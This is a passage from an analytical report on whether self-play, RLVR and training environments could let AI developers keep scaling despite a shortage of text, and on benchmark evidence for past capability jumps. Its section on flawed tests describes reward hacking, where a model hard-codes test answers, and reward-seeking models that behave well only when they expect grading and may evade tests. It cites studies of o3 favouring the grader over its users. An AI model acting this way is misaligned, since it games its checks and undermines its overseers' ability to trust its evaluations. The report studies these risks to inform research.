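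Schröder then tested whether the rounds of self-improvement had helped by training on 2,100 programs that the original model wrote without them. This gave 14.6%, and the difference of 2.1 points was too small to settle the question. Most of the gain seems to have come from having more checked examples rather than from an improved model writing better problems. The same loop produced no gain for an agent with 27 billion parameters or on tasks involving whole code repositories. This is a small study by one author at a small firm, but few other studies compare self-play with an equal amount of data from the starting model.

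### Pretraining without any human text

All these methods begin with a model already trained on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) instead begins with two randomly initialized models. Its method is the closest language-model equivalent to AlphaGo Zero, and the only self-play method here intended for pretraining.

One model, the generator, writes short computer programs. A universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can in principle run any program, executes them and outputs sequences of bytes. The other model, the learner, trains to predict the next byte. The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, and every string of instructions runs without error. Text, image and sound files are also sequences of bytes, so the same learner can try to predict any of them.

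The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. Rewarding difficulty would fail, because a program can make its output harder to predict by mixing in random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward outputs that would push the learner further in the direction in which it has already been learning:

r = |g · PΔ|

Here g is the gradient of the learner's loss on the new output, which gives the direction and size of the change that training on that output would call for. Δ is the difference between the learner's current parameters and those it had halfway through its training so far. P rescales each parameter as the training algorithm does.

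A pattern the learner has already mastered produces a gradient close to zero, so the reward is small. Random bytes produce large gradients, but these should point in no consistent direction and so match poorly with what the learner has learned over time. The reward is largest for a sequence that the learner predicts badly but that builds on patterns it has begun to learn. Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several others in small experiments. The generator also retrains on its best earlier programs and slightly altered copies of them, which keeps it from forgetting useful ones.

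They then tested the learner on natural data that it had never trained on, including English text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its loss fell smoothly as they spent more compute, C, on self-play, and followed a power law:

L = E + A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was comparable to those other researchers had found when training directly on the same kinds of data, so the reducible part of the loss shrank at a similar rate. This doesn't mean the models did equally well, because the floor, E, is higher for a model that has never seen natural data. The experiment also relied on some natural data, since the researchers used scores on web text and DNA to choose training settings.

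To test whether the generator helped, the researchers replaced it with random sampling from the same programming language, favouring short programs, and loss fell much more slowly. By round 512, the generator had found a program that prints the Fibonacci numbers. A search through 164 million random programs found none, which implies that random sampling would need more than 53,000 rounds on average. A fresh learner also learned more from programs produced later in the generator's training than from earlier ones.

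Cowsik and colleagues also trained models on strings that had the nested structure of sentences, generated with random grammars. These models did worse than the self-play models on images, music and speech, but better on text and code. This is less encouraging for anyone who wants to replace text, because a simple method designed by people still worked better than the self-play method for predicting language.

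### Facts and structure

How could made-up number sequences help a model predict English at all? Cowsik and colleagues distinguish two things that a model learns from natural data. Contingent information consists of facts about a particular world, such as the names of rivers or the spelling of English words. Universal structure consists of patterns that turn up in many kinds of data, such as copying, nesting and repetition with small changes. They divide the text penalty in the Chinchilla law accordingly:

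L = E + A/N^a + B/D_c^b + G/D_u^g

Self-play can increase the amount of universal structure available to the model (D_u) for as long as there is compute to run it, but it does not change the amount of contingent information available (D_c).

This also explains how AlphaZero could learn so much from only the rules of chess. The rules determine which moves are good, and finding those moves takes only calculation. A model can't calculate from first principles when a particular king died, so it has to get the date from text.

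Self-play's value to a developer short of text therefore depends on how much of the text penalty comes from missing structure. Suppose a developer starts with Chinchilla and 1.4 trillion tokens, has no new text, and spends all additional compute on a larger model. The table, calculated from the corrected Chinchilla constants, gives the share of the remaining text penalty that self-play would have to remove to match a run with as much fresh text as it could use.

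| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Share of the text penalty to remove |
|---|---|
| 10× | 10% |
| 100× | 30% |
| 10,000× | 64% |

This estimate excludes the compute that self-play would use, so the true requirement is somewhat higher. If half the penalty came from missing structure, self-play could more than make up for a text shortage at a hundred times the compute, but not at ten thousand times.

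Nobody yet knows what the share is for a large language model. Cowsik and colleagues cautiously take the similar exponents as a sign that universal structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. That may be true of very small models but much less true of large ones. A model trained on trillions of tokens has encountered nesting and copying countless times but many facts only once or twice, so what it still lacks is probably mostly facts. But long chains of reasoning are also rare in ordinary text, and self-play might supply that kind of structure if it worked with larger models and longer programs.

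All the models in the study had fewer than 25 million parameters, so Chinchilla was at least 2,800 times larger. Training one such learner on the full 34 billion tokens takes at most about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Cowsik and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not expect it to replace natural data. They suggest self-play might be more useful as an addition to ordinary pretraining, starting from a model already trained on the available text.

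### How far up the scale the evidence goes

In board games, self-play has worked with thousands of chips and produced the strongest players of its time. The published results for language models are much smaller:

| Method | Largest model that improved | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | 14 billion parameters | Python |
| *R-Zero* | 8 billion | The most common answer |
| *J-Zero* | 8 billion | A judge that keeps learning |
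| *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* | 7 billion | The Lean proof checker and a guide |
| *The Frontier Must Grow* | 4 billion | The Lua interpreter |
| *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* | Under 25 million | The learner's own progress |

Google DeepMind has used part of the idea. According to Bailey and colleagues, AlphaProof, its system for olympiad-level mathematics, trains on problems from a Gemini model that does not learn during the process. In their own experiments, a fixed proposer like this did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than a proposer that kept learning, because the solver soon mastered all the problems the fixed one produced. Leading developers publish little about how they train their models, so some may already use fuller forms of self-play at a much larger scale.

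The small experiments give mixed evidence about how well self-play would work in frontier models. Gains grew with model size in *Absolute Zero*, and larger models took longer to stall in *R-Zero*, which suggests that frontier models could get more out of self-play. Schröder's experiment with a 27-billion-parameter agent failed, which points the other way, though it tested only one configuration. Researchers have also been removing the obstacles one at a time, with better judges, clearer targets and longer runs. If that continues, the gains from self-play would come gradually over several years.

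A sudden gain is most plausible in code and formal mathematics, where a developer could run many more rounds without paying people to check the answers. The size of the gain would depend on how far those skills carry over to other work. In *Absolute Zero*, a model that practiced on code also improved at mathematics. That is encouraging, but both subjects reward exact reasoning, and neither can teach a model the facts it would have learned from more text.

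## Can more training environments put the capacity to use?

Self-play works best in language models when an outside check, such as a Python interpreter or the proof checker Lean, determines which attempts succeed. Developers already rely on such checks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model practises on tasks and a verifier scores each attempt. RLVR produced the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in 2024. If a shortage of practice tasks limits RLVR, the scenario's breakthrough could be a way to make huge numbers of good training environments.

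### RLVR on one task

Take a small programming task: write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. A programmer has written the instructions and five tests, each with a list and its correct answer. Training on this task then goes as follows:

1. The model makes 16 separate attempts. Each consists of some reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens, and then a function. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
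2. A program runs every function on the five lists. Suppose four functions get all five answers right, and the other 12 fail at least one test, perhaps because they mishandle repeated numbers.
3. Each attempt that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and each of the others earns 0.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward, r, with the rest of the group. In a common version, an attempt's advantage is (r − mean) / standard deviation. With four passes in 16, the advantage is 1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure.
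5. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A cap on the size of the change keeps one batch from distorting the model.

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a reward model trained on people's preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works similarly but makes the reward model optional. Once the tests for checking answers exist, nobody has to write or grade solutions.

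If all 16 attempts at a problem pass, or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) therefore leave such problems out of each update, and they permanently drop any problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts. As the model improves, a fixed set of tasks has fewer problems left that it can learn from.

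### Plenty of compute, few tasks

RLVR can use a lot of compute for each piece of human work. In the standard setup that Khatri and colleagues used, the model makes 16 attempts at each mathematics problem and can write up to 14,336 tokens per attempt. It can therefore write up to about 229,000 tokens in a single pass over a 100-token problem. For a model with N parameters, writing each of those tokens and training on it takes about 8N FLOP, while pretraining once on the problem takes only 6N per token. RLVR can thus use about 3,000 times as much compute as one pretraining pass over the same human-written text.

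A developer with spare chips and little text would welcome this but would soon need more tasks. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 chip-hours on about 52,000 problems, or about two per problem. At that rate, 100,000 chips would use up 37 million problems in a month. Frontier models are much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model in that run, and they work on longer tasks. Even if each problem took a hundred times as much compute, a month's training would need 370,000 problems, all of suitable difficulty and with reliable verifiers.

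### How gains grow with compute

To find out what more compute buys, Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 chip-hours comparing training recipes. They found that the share of attempts that succeed, R, follows an S-shaped curve as compute, C, increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the largest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

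When B is about 2, as it was for the best recipe in one set of tests, taking a model from 10% to 90% of its total gain requires nine times the compute. After that, extra compute on the same problems adds very little. Other changes raise the ceiling. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a better final result. Larger models also did better. A mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

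Gains looked much slower in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), an analysis of OpenAI's published charts by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In the chart for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in inference compute, which a model uses while answering, raised it from about 20% to 80%. In a later chart, the score of o3, the next model in the series, rose from about 26% to 88% after a 10,000-fold increase in training. Ord concluded that matching the benefit of 100 times the inference compute takes roughly 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

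Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) yields little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts, whereas in RLVR it may write 10,000 tokens and get only a pass or fail on its final answer. Ord estimates that RLVR yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

The early gains added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning started from a small base. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining alone. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord thought that the leading companies were close to this point, and that perhaps one more jump remained that would add little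 to the total.

The two curves have very different slopes. If AIME scores follow an S-curve from 0% to 100%, Ord's rule implies a B of about 0.3, compared with 2 in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues. But those experiments tested a model on problems from the same collection as its training problems, while OpenAI's charts use an outside exam and do not show what the models trained on. Ord also estimated the o1 curves from a chart with no numbers on its compute axis. Both curves show that adding chips to an existing recipe brings steadily smaller returns, which is the most important point for the scenario. By Ord's rule, the two- to fivefold increase in training compute that a developer might get by redirecting research chips would add only about 5 to 10 points to a mid-range score.

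Results from 2026 show that either an S-curve or a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) can fit a training run. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. They also note that Meta reported straight-line gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model in April 2026, so at least one large developer had not reached a plateau.

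RLVR depends on pretraining too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models of 10 sizes that were pretrained with 11 different compute budgets and then learned to solve puzzles. At a given size, models with more pretraining did better after learning from worked examples, the last step before reinforcement learning. A text shortage that weakened pretraining would therefore give RLVR a worse starting point, and using the spare compute for practice would make up for only part of the loss.

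### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, a developer would eventually run out of latent abilities to improve, however many chips and tasks it had.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Consider a made-up exam with two problems:

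| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 40% | 2% | 21% | 86% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 53% |

Training has more than doubled the average score on a single attempt. But it has also made the model's rare successes on problem B much rarer, so the untrained model does better when both get 64 attempts.

Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in 2025. Cheng and colleagues found it again when they trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 12 billion on 48,000 mathematics problems. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1,024, especially in mathematics.

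A small November experiment in *What Broke & Why* (2026) had the same result. Training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8 points, but at 64 attempts the original model solved more problems. The write-up calls the answer "decisive", which is too strong for a test with 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues, however, argued in 2025 that RLVR does broaden what a model can solve if it runs for long enough. According to Khatri and colleagues, they used 16,000 chip-hours to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks, and found solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities. Xumeng Wen and colleagues found that the comparison can change if researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer, since a model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right number by faulty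 reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues also found an exception in BoxNet, a task that the untrained Qwen model rarely solved. Training the model on mathematics raised its pass@1 on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Large gains in pass@k tended to appear where the original model did badly.

They also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from all 16 of the original model's answers to the same question. This is weaker evidence of new ability than it seems, because an approach the original model uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Their mathematical model shows that RLVR can widen or narrow the range of problems solved just by changing how often a language model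 uses each strategy it already has.

Settling the matter requires knowing exactly what a model learned before RLVR. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) therefore used an artificial system of rewriting rules, which let them control everything the model saw in pretraining. Their paper, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, reports that RLVR can combine simple skills into new higher-level strategies. A rule system is much simpler than mathematics or programming, but the result makes it hard to maintain that RLVR can never build anything new. The AI systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 cannot have copied the proofs from their training text. But those proofs do not isolate the effect of RLVR, because nobody has given the same problems and the same number of attempts to the versions of the models from before RLVR.

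Most likely, RLVR builds on occasional successes, which can lead to abilities the original model would almost never have shown. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, 16 attempts have a 1.6% chance of including a success, and 1,024 attempts have a 64% chance. Spare compute can therefore let a model learn some harder tasks. It doesn't help with a task the model never solves, so a developer also needs easier tasks that lead up to it.

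### Why variety matters

An environment includes the tools a model can use, the way its surroundings respond and the information it gets back. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) separates three ways to give a model more practice: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, setting new tasks in the same environment, and building new environments. Returning a parcel and changing an address are different tasks in a simulated online shop, while a hospital's booking system is a different environment.

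New environments appear to help more than additional tasks or attempts. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with Qwen models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. When the other two were already plentiful, adding environments reduced error fastest and adding attempts reduced it slowest. When there were few environments, adding tasks brought almost no benefit.

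*Agent-World* (2026) tested how training on more automatically built environments affects a model's tool use. The model's average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no such environments to 38.5% with 1,978. Scores rose sharply between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500, but more slowly from 500 to 1,978. If that pattern holds at larger scales, a tenfold increase in similar environments would help a developer with 50 of them far more than one with 5,000.

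More varied training is valuable partly because skills transfer unreliably from one subject to another. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics always improved mathematics, but scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions for the Qwen and Gemma models, though both had trained on the same problems. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on all other tasks. A developer that wants a model to do accounting or laboratory planning may therefore have to build environments for each. The gains would then come gradually, as developers covered one field after another, unless training in enough fields began to improve performance in the rest.

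### Where environments come from

Contractors and specialist firms build environments by hand. This is easier to afford, relative to the cost of training, when the model spends more compute on each task. At $3 per chip-hour, the largest run by Khatri and colleagues cost about $6 per problem. If an expert charged $500 to write and test a task, creating the task would cost more than 80 times as much as training on it. For a frontier model that uses a hundred times the compute per task, the two costs would be roughly equal. Keeping 100,000 chips busy for a month would take 370,000 tasks, which would cost $185 million, compared with $216 million for the chip time.

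These prices are illustrative, but they suggest that the leading developers could pay for hand-built tasks on a large scale. Finding enough experts and checking that their tests work could be harder than finding the money. Developers can also reuse good tasks for later models until the tasks become too easy.

Existing material can provide tasks at lower cost. A software repository records past changes to a program, and many bug fixes come with tests. A developer can restore a bug, ask the model to fix it, and run the tests to check the fix. According to *What is Reinforcement Learning?*, an online summary of the field, a system called SWE-RL was the first to apply RLVR to real software engineering, and it solved 41% of the tasks in a standard benchmark.

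*SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play in environments that models write, describes other sources of training environments. SCALER turns programming contest problems into reasoning tasks with adjustable difficulty, and models got steadily better at mathematics as the number and variety of these tasks grew. Webscale-RL turns web pages into training tasks in quantities comparable to pretraining data. Researchers have also turned scientific papers into environments by asking an agent to reproduce the results and having a model grade its work against an automatically written list of criteria.

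Webscale-RL is especially relevant to a text shortage because it gives a developer a second use for pages it has already trained on. But like rewriting, it cannot supply facts that no page contains.

### Could the supply jump?

A sudden increase in the supply of training environments is most plausible if the main limit is the time people have to check them. Suppose models can already write environments, but one in five has a broken test or an impossible task, so an expert has to inspect them all. The supply then grows only as fast as the number of experts. If models became reliable enough to do the inspection, the developer could make as many environments as its chips allowed. A modest improvement in reliability would then greatly increase the supply, and a developer with spare chips could benefit immediately.

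Training environments are software, so models that get better at programming should also get better at building them. This work is as easy to spread across distant sites as writing synthetic text.

A jump in the number of environments would still not guarantee a jump in ability. Gains in *Agent-World* slowed after 500 environments, which suggests that new environments increasingly repeat skills that earlier ones covered. The supply of environments is already growing through many partial methods, and developers do not have to wait for perfect reliability in every field. They can automate programming tasks first, where tests are easy to run, and keep paying experts in fields such as law. Each step would use some of the spare capacity before the next arrived.

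A sudden gain would be most plausible if a new method could produce a new kind of environment, such as realistic projects that last weeks and end with a trustworthy score. Existing methods mostly build on material that comes with an answer, such as a contest problem or a repaired bug, and few long projects have one. Training in these new environments would still take time, because a model must finish or abandon a long task before it can learn from the result. Extra chips can run more attempts at once, but they can't make each attempt much shorter.

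### Tests that reward the wrong thing

A verifier checks only what its tests measure. In the earlier example, a function could store the correct answers to the five test lists and return them. It would earn a reward of 1, and training would make such functions more likely. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not intend.

More compute makes such flaws easier to find. A model that finds a trick once in 10,000 attempts on average probably won't find it in 16, but has a 63% chance of finding it in 10,000. If the model can't solve the task honestly, the trick may be its only success, and the advantage formula strongly reinforces a lone success. When four of 16 attempts succeed, each gets an advantage of 1.73, but a lone success in 16 gets 3.87.

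Building tasks automatically increases the risk of cheating, because nobody reads most of the tests. If 1% of 370,000 tasks had a test that a model could cheat, the model could practise cheating on 3,700 tasks. Developers can reduce the problem by using hidden tests and searching the model's attempts for suspicious solutions, but this brings back some of the checking that automation was supposed to remove.

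A separate concern is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A language model might see that it could cheat on a test, but solve the task properly because it expects the grader to notice. That reason for behaving as intended may no longer apply when the model believes nobody is grading.

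Varied training could favour reasoning about the reward. *Physics of RL*, an online post, models this with simple mathematics in which each attempt at a task uses either thinking about the reward or skills specific to the task. In a single environment, the specific skills can dominate because the AI practises them until they work perfectly. When there are many environments, all of them give practice in working out what the grader rewards, while each specific skill helps mainly in similar environments. In simulations with enough different environments, thinking about the reward came to dominate even when it was very rare at first.

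The result depends on strong assumptions, some of which the post calls unrealistic. It assumes that thinking about the reward helps the model on average, and that this habit transfers between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter pointed out that if a model needs the specific skill anyway, also thinking about the grader may not be worth the effort. General problem-solving skills, which developers want, also transfer widely.

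Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) formally describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests this framework on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

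Direct evidence of reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an experiment on versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions more often did what the grader favored. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post, reported the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This suggests that RLVR need not make every model a reward-seeker, but one failed replication on a different model, done as a course project, does not refute the original result.

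If the prediction about variety is right, the environments that would make the best use of spare capacity would also bring the greatest risk of reward-seeking. A developer that added them gradually could test each model for reward-seeking before training the next. If it added them all in a single large run, it might not discover the problem until the run was over. Even then, the tests might miss it, because a model that reasons about graders may behave well when tested.

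## Has a switch like this already happened?

The closest real case began in 2024, when larger pretraining runs reportedly disappointed the leading developers. Within months, their best models were trained with a different method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Test scores from before and after the change give a fair idea of how abrupt it was.

### From Orion to Gemini 3

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes what anonymous employees told reporters in late 2024. OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but the finished model improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini model also fell short of its developers' hopes, and Anthropic postponed Claude 3.5 Opus.

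Some insiders blamed a shortage of good new text. OpenAI had added synthetic text to Orion's training data, and employees said this made the model too similar to earlier ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the talk of a slowdown, writing, "There is no wall." Amodei saw no evidence of progress levelling off, though he said it could stop at any time.

OpenAI already had an alternative in its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. It had released them on 12 September 2024, about two months before the reports appeared. The full o1 followed in December and o3 in April 2025. Orion came out between them, in February 2025, as GPT-4.5.

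The Epoch Capabilities Index puts all these models on one scale, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The method therefore combines many of them. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, b, and a slope, a, and chooses the values whose predicted scores,

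1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

best match the real ones. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Released | Model | Reasoning model? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | No | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | Yes | 136.6 |
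| December 2024 | o1 | Yes | 142.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (Orion) | No | 137.6 |
| April 2025 | o3 | Yes | 147.1 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 153.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 162.5 |

GPT-4.5, code-named Orion, scored five points below o1, although OpenAI had trained it with roughly ten times as much compute as GPT-4. It still scored two points above the trend for models without reasoning. It disappointed people who had hoped for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but it kept up with the recent pace of pretrained models.

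Gemini 3 seemed to mark the return of large gains from pretraining. Vinyals, speaking about pretraining, called the step from Gemini 2.5 as big as any his team had seen. Gemini 3 Pro scored seven points above the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the index, a very large step for Google. But it scored less than three points above GPT-5 Pro, the previous leader, and about one point below the trend for reasoning models, so it was an ordinary step for the industry. The index also cannot separate the effect of better pretraining from that of more reinforcement learning. One explanation for the apparent pause is that few models released before late 2025 had used much more pretraining compute than GPT-4, so outsiders had little scaling to judge.

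### How big was the jump?

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The first rises by about 6 points a year and the second by 14. The distance between the lines, divided by the old rate, gives the lead of reasoning models in years of earlier progress:

| Date | Old trend | Reasoning trend | Lead, in years at the old rate |
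|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 0.7 |
| February 2025 | 135.6 | 143.8 | 1.3 |
| June 2026 | 143.7 (extended) | 162.0 | 2.8 |

Reasoning models therefore started about nine months ahead of the old trend. By June 2026 they were almost three years ahead, but three quarters of that lead had built up gradually over the previous 21 months.

The size of the first step is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, and the low end is barely above the old trend. The evidence is stronger by December 2024, when even the low end of the interval for o1 was a year ahead of that trend.

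Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked whether two lines describe the data best. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early scores on each of four measures, then tested how well each curve predicted the later ones. For three of the measures, the best description was a one-off jump with the first reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data do not rule out a steady acceleration with no jump.

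In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change in its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. That would fit a gradual start, in which developers used some reinforcement learning on code and mathematics before they released a reasoning model.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, without outside tools. It has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. Still, the other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where RLVR works best. The speed-up may have been much smaller in work that a program cannot check.

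Competition also broke the gains into small steps, and a company that discovers something useful does not keep the benefit to itself for long. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks, then ran each model on the same tasks and fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

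Most of the following estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses 228 tasks. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Released | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 6 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours |
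| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

The horizon less than doubled in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, then rose tenfold in nine months as reasoning models arrived. Much of this apparent leap after a stall disappears on closer inspection.

In METR's long-run trend, which goes back to 2019, time horizons double every 196 days. At that rate from GPT-4 onwards, they would have reached 16 minutes by the release of GPT-4o and 52 minutes by the release of o3. GPT-4o was about nine months behind this trend and o3 about eight months ahead, so roughly half the sudden rise made up for a year of slow growth.

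The scale exaggerates the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Above that, difficulty rises steadily. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 6 minutes to 30 with little real improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a lot.

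Progress in 2025 was fast but included no second leap. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting horizons of eight hours by then, because developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was less than half that long. Greenblatt estimates that the horizon's doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, without any very large jumps.

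*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, estimated that time horizons had recently been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer be scaled up so cheaply. This slowdown had not happened by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, again tenfold a year, and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

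A figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is slower than the 89 days METR gave in January for the period since 2024, but the choice of tasks alone can make a difference of this size, since METR's older set of tasks had given 109 days for the same period. The figures show sustained fast growth but are too rough to show whether it sped up or slowed down during 2026.

METR's time horizons are better evidence about the trend's slope than about any single jump. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, but individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought that forecast was much too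 low, but she warned against taking the new estimate of 12 hours literally.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work looks very different. Companies' internal data include messy tasks that nobody designed for automatic scoring. At an 80% success rate, Naam found that METR-style horizon estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the charts would predict. Low ability on real work does not by itself contradict rapid growth, and four months is a short period. But like the WeirdML result, the comparison suggests that horizons grow steeply mainly on tasks with clear answers.

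Any speed-up in 2026 may also have a cause other than a switch in training data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI that helps with research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning.

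Public scores offer similar evidence but allow another explanation. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and about 22 a year from then until June 2026. Some of the later gain was catching up, since Anthropic began the second period three points behind OpenAI and ended it in the lead. The highest score from any company in mid-August 2026 was about two points below the extrapolated trend.

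### Better training or longer reasoning?

Reinforcement learning made reasoning models better at solving problems and also taught them to make good use of much longer answers. The difference matters because a developer pays for training once but for long reasoning every time somebody uses the model.

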